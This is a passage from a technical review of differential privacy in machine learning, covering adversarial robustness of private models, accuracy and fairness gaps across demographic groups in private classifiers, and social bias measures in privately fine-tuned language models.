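2. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error.
4. If any value has moved further than $\gamma$ from the original, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 20 to 40 times.

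In one line,

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the error and $\Pi$ stands for step 4.

### Early evidence that private models are more fragile

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained small networks from scratch on MNIST. The private network, with $\varepsilon$ below 5, classified 96.5% of unaltered digits correctly, 2.6 points behind the standard one. Under a 40-step PGD attack with magnitude 0.1, the private network's accuracy fell to 60.9% and the standard network's to 80.4%, a gap of almost 20 points. Ordinary image damage also widened the gap. When the brightness of the digits was changed, the standard network classified 96.7% correctly and the private one 27.6%.

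Their CIFAR-10 experiment is closer to fine-tuning, since they pre-trained the first layers on CIFAR-100 and used DP only for the rest. The private network was 11 points less accurate on unaltered images, which made attack results hard to compare, so they used a linear approximation to estimate how far each image was from the nearest point where the prediction would change. On average, this distance was about 11% shorter for the private network.

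In one MNIST experiment, by contrast, private networks trained with large clipping norms stopped losing accuracy as a single-step attack grew stronger, and raising the clipping norm further made accuracy level off at a higher value. Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a sign that a network can sometimes be both private and robust.

### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. If most gradients are zero and the rest are very large, the attack gets stuck even when adversarial examples are close by. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a fragile model look robust.

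Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that gradient masking caused the levelling-off in PGD's success. They trained two kinds of small network on MNIST with many combinations of noise and clipping. Against one private network, trained with a clipping norm of 10 and a noise multiplier of 2, PGD's success stopped rising after about ten steps. They then used an attack that needs no gradients, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original by random steps, keeping it misclassified. Within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1, this attack succeeded on 98.3% of the digits against the private network, compared with 19.1% against the standard network.

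Researchers can also use transferred examples to check for masked gradients. An adversarial example made for one network often fools a similar one, so researchers can craft examples on a network with usable gradients and test them on the suspect network. If these examples work better than a direct attack, the suspect network's gradients are probably masked. The networks that had resisted PGD were among the most vulnerable to transferred examples.

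With a clipping norm of 1, the DP network did much better. At a noise multiplier of 1.3, the gradient-free attack succeeded on 21.6% of digits at distance 1, slightly more than for the standard network, and on 70.9% at distance 2, compared with 83.2% for the standard network. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an overview, nevertheless uses a more extreme result to illustrate the fragility of DP models, a rise in attack success from 19% to 95%. These figures match the gradient-free attack on a network that Boenisch and colleagues trained with settings chosen to produce masked gradients, although the overview gives the attack a different name.

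### A private linear probe that beats the standard one

These networks were all small, and most were trained from scratch. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) tested a fine-tuned model. They fitted a linear probe for CIFAR-10, with and without DP, on SimCLRv2, a network pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. They used two groups of settings, one from an earlier study that aimed for high accuracy and one from their own search for high robust accuracy. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under a 20-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack, with $\varepsilon=2$ for the private models.

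| Attack magnitude | Private, robust settings | Standard, robust settings | Private, accurate settings | Standard, accurate settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 94.3 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| 2/255 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 33.2 | 59.6 |
| 4/255 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| 8/255 | 39.6 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the private model leads the non-private one by 15 points with robust settings, but gets almost everything wrong with accurate settings. The privacy guarantee is the same in both cases, and a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose the model that fails on adversarial inputs.

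The private model's lead is less certain than it looks. Bu and Zhang chose the robust settings at 2/255, where the private model is ahead by only 1.3 points, so neither model was tuned for 4/255. They also searched over both the learning rate and the clipping norm for the private model, while the standard model had only a learning rate to adjust. And the private model gives up 4.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images, which means about 80% more mistakes. A standard model might also become more robust if it gave up that much accuracy. Bu and Zhang partly address this by comparing models at different stages of training at $\varepsilon=8$, where they report that no standard model beat the private ones on both accuracy and robustness.

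### Clipping norm and learning rate

Neither the clipping norm $C$ nor the learning rate $\eta$ affects $\varepsilon$, so a developer can change both freely. They are also closely linked. If $C$ is small enough to shorten every gradient, one step of DP-SGD changes the weights by

$$-\frac{\eta C}{B}\left[\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}+\sigma\xi\right],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

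and only the product $\eta C$ matters. The accurate settings were $\eta=4$ and $C=0.1$, a product of 0.4. The robust settings at $\varepsilon=4$ and $\varepsilon=8$ both had a product of about 0.03.

In a separate experiment at $\varepsilon=2$, Bu and Zhang scaled every gradient to length 1, leaving only the learning rate to choose. Raising it from 1/64 to 1/2 increased ordinary accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut robust accuracy at 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. The standard model also became less robust as its learning rate rose from 1/16 to 2. Its robust accuracy fell from 79.6% to 41.8%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed near 94%. Bu and Zhang recommend small clipping norms and large learning rates, but their results suggest a narrower rule of keeping the product of the two small.

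Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide for choosing a robust model. Two of the study's private models at $\varepsilon=8$ both classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly, but with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, one was 28.1% accurate and the other 4.3%.

A possible reason why large steps hurt comes from Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. They derive an upper limit on the error under attack for a simple network trained with DP-SGD. Compared with the limit for unaltered inputs, it contains an extra amount of the order of

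$$\left[\frac{TC}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{m}\,\sigma_n+\sqrt d\,\sigma_0\right]\gamma\,d^{\,1-1/p},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $m$ reflects the width of the network, $d$ is the number of values in an image patch, $\sigma_n$ is the size of the privacy noise, $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the starting weights and $p$ is the type of norm. The noise leaves random components in the weights, and an attacker can shift the input along them. At a fixed noise multiplier $\sigma_n$ is proportional to $C$, so a smaller clipping norm shrinks the first two terms.

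An upper limit on error that rises with noise doesn't prove that the actual error rises too. Xu and Chen's tests on real images don't settle the question either, because they include no standard model for comparison. The accuracy of their private CIFAR-10 network, trained from scratch at $\varepsilon=3$, fell from 58% to 3% under adversarial perturbations of size 4/255.

### The case for clipping in a linear model

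Bu and Zhang also explain how DP could help. Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes, one tightly packed and one widely spread. In one dimension, with their values, the tight class has mean $-1$ and standard deviation 0.2, and the wide class has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold $t$ to the wide class. An attacker can move any point by $\gamma$ towards the threshold, so the error rate is

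$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma-1-t}{0.2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma-1+t}{0.8}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function from the privacy formulas.

Without an attack, the best threshold is about $-0.50$, close to the tightly packed class because few of that class's points lie beyond it. Under attack, a small shift moves many of those points across this threshold. For $\gamma=0.2$, the best threshold is about $-0.36$. Using it instead lowers the error under attack from 5.9% to 4.4% but raises the ordinary error from 1.8% to 2.3%.

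Ordinary training would move the threshold from $-0.36$ back towards $-0.50$, because the wide class has more points far on the wrong side and those points have larger gradients. If clipping makes every gradient equally long, the gradients of the two classes cancel and the threshold can stay at $-0.36$. Clipping made the private model overconfident in the calibration example in the same way, by evening out large and small gradients.

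The argument shows that clipping permits a robust threshold, but not that training will find one, because with equal classes and equal pulls the forces cancel at any other threshold too. Bu and Zhang prove that every threshold on the robust side of $-0.50$ is the best possible for some attack magnitude, but this would also be true of a standard model with the same threshold. The theory also fixes all the weights and trains only the threshold.

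### Adversarial training and larger networks

Developers who care about robustness usually use adversarial training, which replaces training images with adversarial versions, rather than relying on the learning rate alone. When Bu and Zhang trained both linear probes this way, the standard probe reached 83.1% accuracy under an attack of size 4/255, compared with 75.6% for the private probe at $\varepsilon=2$. Under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5, the two were about level, at 71.2% and 70.5%. The private probe without adversarial training did slightly better than both, at 72.0%, and it kept its lead at size 1. The case for private training is therefore stronger under $\ell_2$ attacks.

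Studies of small networks trained from scratch also find that DP reduces the benefit of adversarial training. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) reports that adding DP lowered robust accuracy from 94.6% to 73.2% on MNIST and from 33.7% to 24.4% on CIFAR-10. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) gives a reason, based on an analysis of a linear classifier. The privacy noise adds a term that grows with the number of input values, so learning to be both private and robust is harder for larger images. In the paper's experiments, the private network's accuracy fell as attacks grew stronger, following a curve similar to the standard network's but shifted.

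The CelebA experiment is the most realistic test, because Bu and Zhang trained every layer of two networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The task was to tell whether a person in a photograph is smiling. On unaltered photographs, a small vision transformer trained with DP at $\varepsilon=2$ nearly matched the standard version, with 92.3% accuracy against 92.9%. Under attacks of size 2/255, the private transformers were between 1.4% and 10.4% accurate and the standard one 0.1%. ResNet18 was about 1% accurate with or without DP. All of these results are far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the small differences between them mean little.

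Part of the reason is the size of the photographs. With about 150,000 pixel values to change, an attacker at 2/255 can move a CelebA image about seven times as far in $\ell_2$ distance as a CIFAR-10 image. A milder $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.25 does separate the ResNet18 models. The standard model scores 66.9%, compared with 57.4% for the private model at $\varepsilon=8$ and 47.0% at $\varepsilon=2$. Bu and Zhang had not searched for robust settings on this dataset.

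The CIFAR-10 results also give reason to question the linear-probe results. The adversarially trained standard probe kept 67.0% at 8/255, while a ResNet-50 with adversarial training in every layer kept 53.5%. It would be surprising if a new last layer on top of ordinary features did so much better. The robust private probe kept 69.7% under a single-step attack and 68.9% under a 20-step attack. Extra steps normally make an attack much stronger against a deep network, but hardly any stronger against a linear function. One possible explanation is that the attack altered the stored features that feed the last layer instead of the pixels. This is only a suspicion, because the paper defines its attacks as changes to the input data, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

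Gradient masking is a less likely explanation. Robust accuracy fell to 1.2% at a perturbation size of 16/255, so the gradients were still useful to the attacker. In the MNIST study, masking also appeared mostly at high clipping norms. But Bu and Zhang did not rule it out, because they used only gradient-based attacks and no transferred examples.

### Guarantees against any attack

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. In randomised smoothing, the usual method, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe against any $\ell_2$ change smaller than

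$$r=\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $s=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, for example, $r$ is 0.32.

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) found in *Augment then Smooth* that ordinary DP training gives weak robustness certificates. They instead trained on several noisy copies of each image and averaged the copies' gradients before clipping. Clipping the average limits the original image's influence just as in ordinary DP training, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, this method certified up to 2.5 times as many correct predictions as the leading earlier method with the same privacy guarantee.

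*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the mathematics of DP to the pixels of an input rather than to training, so it protects predictions but not training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) describe a trade-off between privacy and robustness in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, but it concerns defences against image reconstruction other than DP training.

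### Missing tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the linear-probe comparison, with or without attacks that do not need gradients. The gap is larger for language models, although suitable attacks have existed for years. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced words in a text with others that preserve its meaning, and successfully attacked BERT on text classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Private language models come within a few points of standard ones on these kinds of task, but there seems to be no published test of how a privately fine-tuned language model withstands such an attack. Bu and Zhang left language models to future work. Sha and colleagues note that methods for making models less sensitive to DP's own noise, some of which borrow from adversarial training, have also been tried mainly on images.

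## Performance across demographic groups in classifiers

A private model's overall accuracy can be within a point or two of a standard model's even if it does much worse on one demographic group. If a group makes up 2% of the test set, a 30-point loss in that group lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Researchers therefore measure performance separately for each group.

### Measures of disparity and fairness

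For a group $A$, Berrada and colleagues define the disparity as

$$\text{Disp}_A=\text{AUC}(\text{everyone})-\text{AUC}(A).$$

A positive value means the model ranks cases less well within the group than in the whole population. Other researchers use accuracy and compare the groups with each other. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, for example, defines accuracy disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

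Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, list several other measures of group fairness. Each one requires something different to be equal across groups:

- demographic parity: how often the model makes a positive prediction;
- predictive parity: how often its positive predictions are right;
- equal opportunity: the share of true positives that it misses;
- predictive equality: the share of true negatives that it wrongly flags;
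- equalized odds: both of these error rates at once.

Some fairness criteria conflict. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors, but it flags people in the first group three times as often, which violates demographic parity.

Researchers isolate the effect of DP by comparing each group's results in the private model with its results in the standard model. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, propose that DP should reduce accuracy by the same amount for every group. A private model can meet this criterion and still be unfair, because it keeps any accuracy gap between groups that the standard model had.

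### Larger losses for underrepresented groups

The concern that DP harms minorities goes back to Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In a survey of earlier work, Berrada and colleagues put the accuracy gap at about 12%.

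That figure is uncertain. The test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces. At 80% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about four points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different photo collection, so the two groups differed in more than skin colour.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found similar results on other tasks. When they classified faces by age, private training reduced accuracy most for the groups that the standard model already classified least accurately. They also fine-tuned an ImageNet network to sort photographs of plants and animals into eight classes at $\varepsilon=4.67$. The private model nearly matched the standard one on the large classes but did much worse on most of the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models classified them well despite having few images of them.

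For text, the researchers trained a small network with pre-trained word representations to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. DP again reduced accuracy more for the smaller group. However, the task was partly artificial. The private model had trained poorly on the original tweets, so the researchers made learning easier by adding to most tweets an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the dialect.

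Their clearest numbers come from a small network trained from scratch on handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. The standard model classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos correctly, while the private model, at $\varepsilon=6.23$, classified 77% of eights and 98% of twos correctly. Berrada and colleagues' survey lists a gap of only about 2.5% for this experiment, which does not match these figures and is another reason to treat the 12% for faces with caution.

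### How clipping can favour the majority

Suppose a batch contains ninety majority examples, each pulling a weight upward with strength 1, and ten minority examples, each pulling it downward with strength 9. Each group pulls with a total strength of 90, so the weight doesn't move. If every pull is clipped at 1, the majority still pulls with a total strength of 90, but the minority pulls with only 10. The weight then moves up until the majority's examples fit so well that their average pull has dropped to about one ninth. Meanwhile, the minority's errors can grow without increasing its pull, because each of its examples is already at the clipping limit.

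This is the effect that made private models overconfident, except that here the large gradients come from a particular group.

Xu and colleagues put the harm from clipping and noise into one formula. If a batch contains $b_k$ examples from group $k$, the expected error in that group's average gradient is at most

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon b_k}+\frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i=1}^{b_k}\max\bigl(0,\lVert g_i\rVert-C\bigr),$$

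where $C$ is the clipping norm, $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget for this one step. The formula assumes a slightly different kind of noise from that in DP-SGD, which makes it simpler. The first term is the error from noise and the second the error from clipping.

In the example, with $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the minority has a noise error of 0.1 and a clipping error of 8, while the majority has a noise error of about 0.01 and no clipping error. Raising $C$ to 9 removes the minority's clipping error but makes the noise error nine times as large for both groups. Because this reduces error for the minority but increases it for the majority, the clipping norm that is best on average may not be best for each group.

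In the digit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, clipping without noise lowered accuracy on the underrepresented eights from 97% to 93%, as did noise without clipping. The two together lowered it to 77%. A likely reason is that the common digits influence training less once the network has learned them, so it can still slowly learn the eights from clipped gradients. Noise of similar size to those gradients disrupts this slow learning.

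### When the larger group loses more

Size is only one reason a group may have large gradients. Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and predicted income from two census datasets, Adult and Dutch. They do not describe any pre-training. The table shows accuracy in percent at $\varepsilon$ between 2.66 and 6.55.

| Data and group | Examples | Standard | Private | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
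| Digits, twos | 5,958 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 7.1 |
| Digits, eights | 500 | 92.9 | 24.9 | 68.1 |
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 2.8 |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 15.3 |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 4.7 |

Under DP-SGD, men lost more accuracy than women in both census datasets, although men were the larger group in Adult and about half of the Dutch data. In the Dutch data, men's accuracy was 2.7 points higher than women's without DP and 8 points lower with it. In both datasets, men also had the larger average gradient under DP-SGD.

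Xu and colleagues used the same imbalance as Bagdasaryan and colleagues and nearly the same $\varepsilon$, but their private model classified only 25% of the eights correctly, compared with 77% in the original study. A disparity measured in a single private model can therefore reflect its training as much as its privacy guarantee.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to give each group its own clipping norm:

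$$C_k=C_0\left(1+\frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right).$$

Here $C_0$ is a base value, $m_k/b_k$ is the share of group $k$ whose gradients are longer than $C_0$, and $m/b$ is the same share for the whole batch. The algorithm adds noise to these counts so that they do not leak information. In the example above with $C_0=1$, all ten minority gradients are longer than $C_0$ and none of the majority's are, so the minority gets a clipping norm of 11, the majority keeps 1, and the two groups' pulls balance again. However, the noise must scale with the larger norm, so it is now eleven times as strong. The developer also needs to know which group each training example belongs to.

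### The chest X-ray audit

Berrada and colleagues tested whether these disparities appear in accurate fine-tuned models. They took the pre-trained chest X-ray classifiers from their accuracy comparison and fine-tuned each version 20 times with different random seeds.

For MIMIC-CXR, Berrada and colleagues linked the X-rays to hospital admission records and grouped patients by sex, five age ranges, six categories of race and three types of insurance. They also combined sex with age and sex with race. They excluded patients whose records were inconsistent about race or insurance. CheXpert includes only age and sex, and its official test set includes neither, so they divided its training set into new training, validation and test sets, keeping each patient's images in the same set, and trained the models again.

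At $\varepsilon=8$, private and standard models had similar AUC disparities on both datasets. The differences between their disparities varied more for small groups but averaged close to zero. Since the private models had a lower AUC overall, most groups lost a similar amount. On MIMIC-CXR, for example, a group whose disparity stayed the same lost 1.6 points, the same as the overall population.

The results for the worst-off groups are less reassuring. Berrada and colleagues also recorded the largest disparity within each type of group at $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 8. On MIMIC-CXR, this maximum disparity shrank as the privacy guarantee became weaker. The standard models had higher maximum disparities than the private ones for age and insurance, but for race and sex the maximum was largest under the strongest privacy and smallest without DP, which is what one would expect if DP did some harm.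 On CheXpert, the standard models had higher maximum disparities than the private ones.

Berrada and colleagues also fitted a line to see whether the difference in disparity between private and standard models depended on group size. On CheXpert, the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from $-6.63\times10^{-7}$ to $6.37\times10^{-7}$, so there was no clear trend. On MIMIC-CXR, the interval was entirely above zero, from $5.7\times10^{-7}$ to $3.23\times10^{-6}$.

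The MIMIC-CXR result does not show whether DP put small groups at a disadvantage, because the paper does not specify which model's disparity was subtracted from the other's. The positive slope means that small groups fared relatively better under DP than large ones if the standard model's disparity was subtracted from the private model's, and relatively worse if the subtraction was reversed.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached similarly favourable conclusions about medical imaging in two 2023 papers, *Private, fair and accurate* and *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models comes at no performance costs*.

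Pre-training alone cannot explain why the X-ray results look so much better than the earlier ones, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues' face and species classifiers also started from pre-trained networks. Their rarest group had 500 training images, and they used batches of 256 faces or 32 nature photographs, while Berrada and colleagues used batches of 4,096 X-rays and settings chosen for DP. One study measured accuracy and the other measured AUC. No experiment here changes these factors one at a time on the same data.

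### Does disparity come from low accuracy?

Berrada and colleagues hypothesize that the large disparities in earlier work came from the private models' low accuracy and are not an inherent effect of privacy. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch, treating each class of image as a group. A private model with 81% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$ had wider gaps between classes than a standard model with 93% accuracy. When they stopped standard training early, at about 80% accuracy, the standard model did about as badly on its worst class as the private model did. Throughout training, private models did at least as well on the worst class, cats, as standard models with the same overall accuracy.

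Extreme class imbalance can create a disparity that low overall accuracy does not explain. With about 500 cat images in the training set, a tenth of the usual number, the private model never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%. Cars are easier to recognise. With a quarter or half of the usual number of car images, the private model did as well on cars as a standard model of equal overall accuracy, but with a tenth it did much worse.

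The order of difficulty also changed with the privacy level. Excluding cats and birds, deer were the hardest class when $\varepsilon$ was below 4, and dogs were the hardest when it was above 4. A developer who identifies the worst-off group at one privacy level would need to check again after changing the level.

Comparing private and standard models at equal accuracy helps identify the cause of a disparity, but it understates the practical effect of DP, because a developer who could train a standard model to 93% accuracy would not stop at 80%. If DP lowers accuracy and lower accuracy widens the gaps between groups, adopting DP still widens them. The hypothesis that lower accuracy explains the wider gaps is therefore reassuring mainly where private models are nearly as accurate as standard ones, as they are with fine-tuning on large datasets.

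### Accuracy gaps and AUC gaps

A model can perform equally well across groups by AUC but not by accuracy. If a classifier gives every sick woman a higher score than every healthy woman, its AUC for women is 100%. If DP then lowers every woman's score by the same amount, the order stays the same, and so does the AUC. But more sick women fall below the threshold for a diagnosis, so accuracy for women drops. Berrada and colleagues chose AUC because it does not require picking a threshold, and they acknowledge that real decisions need other measures too.

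Demelius and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They trained small networks at $\varepsilon=5$ on four tabular and two image datasets, and compared three measures of performance and six of fairness. The paper doesn't mention pre-training. DP significantly lowered overall performance on all six datasets. The table shows where DP also significantly widened the gap between two groups when the private model used settings suited to the standard model. AUC-PR is a variant of AUC that gives more weight to the positive class.

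| Dataset | Groups compared | Accuracy gap | AUC gap | AUC-PR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | wider | – | – |
| LSAC (bar exam results) | Sex | – | – | wider |
| Compas (re-arrest) | Sex | wider | wider | wider |
| ACSEmployment (employment) | Vision difficulty | – | wider | wider |
| CelebA (gender from faces) | Wearing glasses | wider | wider | wider |
| MNIST (digits) | Twos and eights | wider | wider | wider |

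Some of these entries may be due to chance, since there were only five runs per model and no correction for the number of tests. Still, the results for Adult are a reason not to treat equal AUC as proof of equal accuracy.

The study was partly a response to de Oliveira and colleagues (2023), who argued that DP need not increase unfairness if developers tune the private model separately. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 combinations of settings for each dataset. Tuning raised the private model's accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the model's accuracy gap on only three, and fully removed the gap added by DP on only one, Compas.

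Their results partly support Berrada and colleagues' hypothesis, since settings with higher accuracy often had smaller gaps. On CelebA and MNIST, even the most accurate private models had wider gaps than the standard models, but these private models were also less accurate. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the gaps would close if the private models were as accurate as the standard ones.

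Demelius and colleagues also tested a method that shrinks all gradients by the same factor, much like the global clipping that Bu and colleagues proposed for calibration. In the example of ninety and ten, dividing every gradient by nine leaves a total of 10 on each side, so the two sides still balance. After tuning, the method narrowed the accuracy gap significantly on CelebA and MNIST but not on the other four datasets.

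### Groups defined by outcome as well as identity

In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) divided people more finely, by both a protected attribute and the correct answer. They trained small networks from scratch, with and without DP, on tabular data from a bank's marketing campaign, the Compas re-arrest records and a health survey called MEPS. The privileged group is people aged 25 or over in the bank data and white people in the other two datasets. The table shows how many points of accuracy each subgroup gained or lost with DP at $\varepsilon=8$.

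| Dataset | Unprivileged, unfavourable outcome | Privileged, unfavourable outcome | Unprivileged, favourable outcome | Privileged, favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | +12.9 | +4.0 | −48.7 | −43.6 |
| Compas | −2.9 | +8.6 | −7.6 | −26.3 |
| MEPS | +2.3 | +9.5 | −27.1 | −48.8 |

Losses in accuracy depended more on people's actual outcomes than on their demographic group. In the bank data, accuracy fell by over 40 points for people with a favourable outcome, whatever their age, and rose for those with an unfavourable one, because the private network had become more likely to predict the unfavourable outcome. Comparing overall accuracy by age would largely miss this, because the gains and losses partly cancel within each age group.

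A model can also score well on fairness because it performs poorly for every group. In the MEPS data, the private network correctly identified fewer than 5% of the people with a favourable outcome in each group, so the equal opportunity difference between the groups could not exceed five percentage points. Suleymanov and colleagues found that fairness scores often improved under DP for this reason.

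These losses are probably larger than necessary, because Suleymanov and colleagues trained the private network with the same settings as the standard one, including a batch size of 64, which is small for DP-SGD.

Small groups also have more to gain from privacy, because without DP, membership inference attacks worked best on the smallest subgroups. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's output for that record is proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group. DP brought the attacks to within two points of the 50% expected from guessing for all the subgroups in the table. Training on a minority's records without DP would therefore avoid the loss of accuracy for that group but expose the people most at risk from these attacks.

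### What the impossibility results rule out

Cummings and colleagues (2019) proved that a classifier cannot satisfy both exact differential privacy ($\delta=0$) and exact equal opportunity unless its accuracy is trivial. The conflict follows from the definition of exact privacy. If a training algorithm can never produce a certain model from one dataset, it can never produce it from a neighbouring dataset, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero is zero. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the set of possible models must be the same for every dataset.

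An algorithm that always produces an exactly fair model can therefore output only models that are fair on every possible dataset. A model that gives everyone the same answer meets this requirement, since its error rates are the same in every group. A model that distinguishes between people will violate equal opportunity on some dataset, even if it is exactly fair on the given one.

The theorem does not rule out a model with small differences between groups, or one that is fair with high probability. It also does not directly cover DP-SGD as researchers normally use it, because $\delta$ is then above zero. The theorem concerns equal opportunity, so it does not limit how similar the AUC can be across groups.

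Sanyal and colleagues (2022) addressed accuracy more directly. According to Berrada and colleagues' summary, they showed that in some worst cases a classifier cannot be private, fair and accurate at once, depending on how the labels are assigned and the number of minority subgroups. The difficulty is clearest for a subgroup with one member, because DP is meant to keep a model from learning what only one record shows.

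The privacy restriction weakens quickly as a group grows. If $\delta=0$, removing $k$ people from the data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 2.7 for one person and about 22,000 for ten. The definition therefore allows a model to learn a lot from a group with hundreds of members, even though DP-SGD failed to learn to recognise 500 cats.

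## Social bias tests in language models

A language model can be biased even when a task has no correct answer, for example by completing sentences with stereotypes or by writing more harshly about one group than another. Researchers test for this social bias in four main ways.

In sentence scoring, they compare the probabilities that a model gives to nearly identical sentences. StereoSet, a common benchmark, presents sentences in threes. Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, give the example of a housekeeper who is "a Mexican" (the stereotype), "an American" (the anti-stereotype) or "a banana" (nonsense). The score of a sentence is its average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of one. If the sentence has $n$ tokens and the model gives the $i$-th one the probability $q_i$ after reading those before it, the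 score is

$$\frac{\log q_1+\log q_2+\dots+\log q_n}{n}.$$

The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the stereotype scores higher than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is neutral. A separate language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which at least one of the two meaningful sentences scores higher than the nonsense one.

In completion tests, the model continues prompts about different groups, and an automatic classifier rates the results for toxicity, sentiment or regard (how favourably the text presents the person). In classification tests, researchers compare the model's error rates or AUC between groups. In question tests, researchers describe a situation involving two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype.

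### Toxicity and stereotypes after private fine-tuning

In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million weights, on 1.8 million rows of Wikipedia text. They measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, using 468 pairs of prompts that differed only in a gendered word, such as "The man should work as a" and "The woman should work as a". They also used stereotype scores, which cover race and religion.

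| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2 |
| Standard | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=3$ | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=10$ | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=20$ | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2 |

The toxicity gap between female and male prompts is three to five times as large in the private models as in the standard one. Some of this reflects how little the private models learned from Wikipedia. Standard fine-tuning cut toxicity after male prompts by three quarters, while private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=3$ left it close to the pre-trained level. The ratio of toxicity after female prompts to toxicity after male prompts is similar in these two models, at 1.9 in the standard model and 1.8 at $\varepsilon=3$.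 But weak learning can't explain all of the larger gap, because all three private models were more toxic after female prompts than the pre-trained model had been.

The toxicity gap also grew as the privacy guarantee weakened, which would be surprising if privacy noise caused the gap. Across all their measures, Srivastava and colleagues report that bias generally fell, though unevenly, as $\varepsilon$ rose.

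The stereotype scores suggest that DP mostly preserved bias already present in the pre-trained model. Standard fine-tuning lowered the score by three points, and the private models scored between the pre-trained and standard models. These differences are also small. The test used at most 1,296 sentence sets, so each score has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, although testing every model on the same sentences makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

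Srivastava and colleagues also computed six measures of gender bias, all of which were higher with DP. Two of them average the absolute difference within each pair of prompts. For toxicity $t$, with completions $s^{(1)}(p)$ and $s^{(2)}(p)$ for the male and female versions of prompt $p$, the measure is

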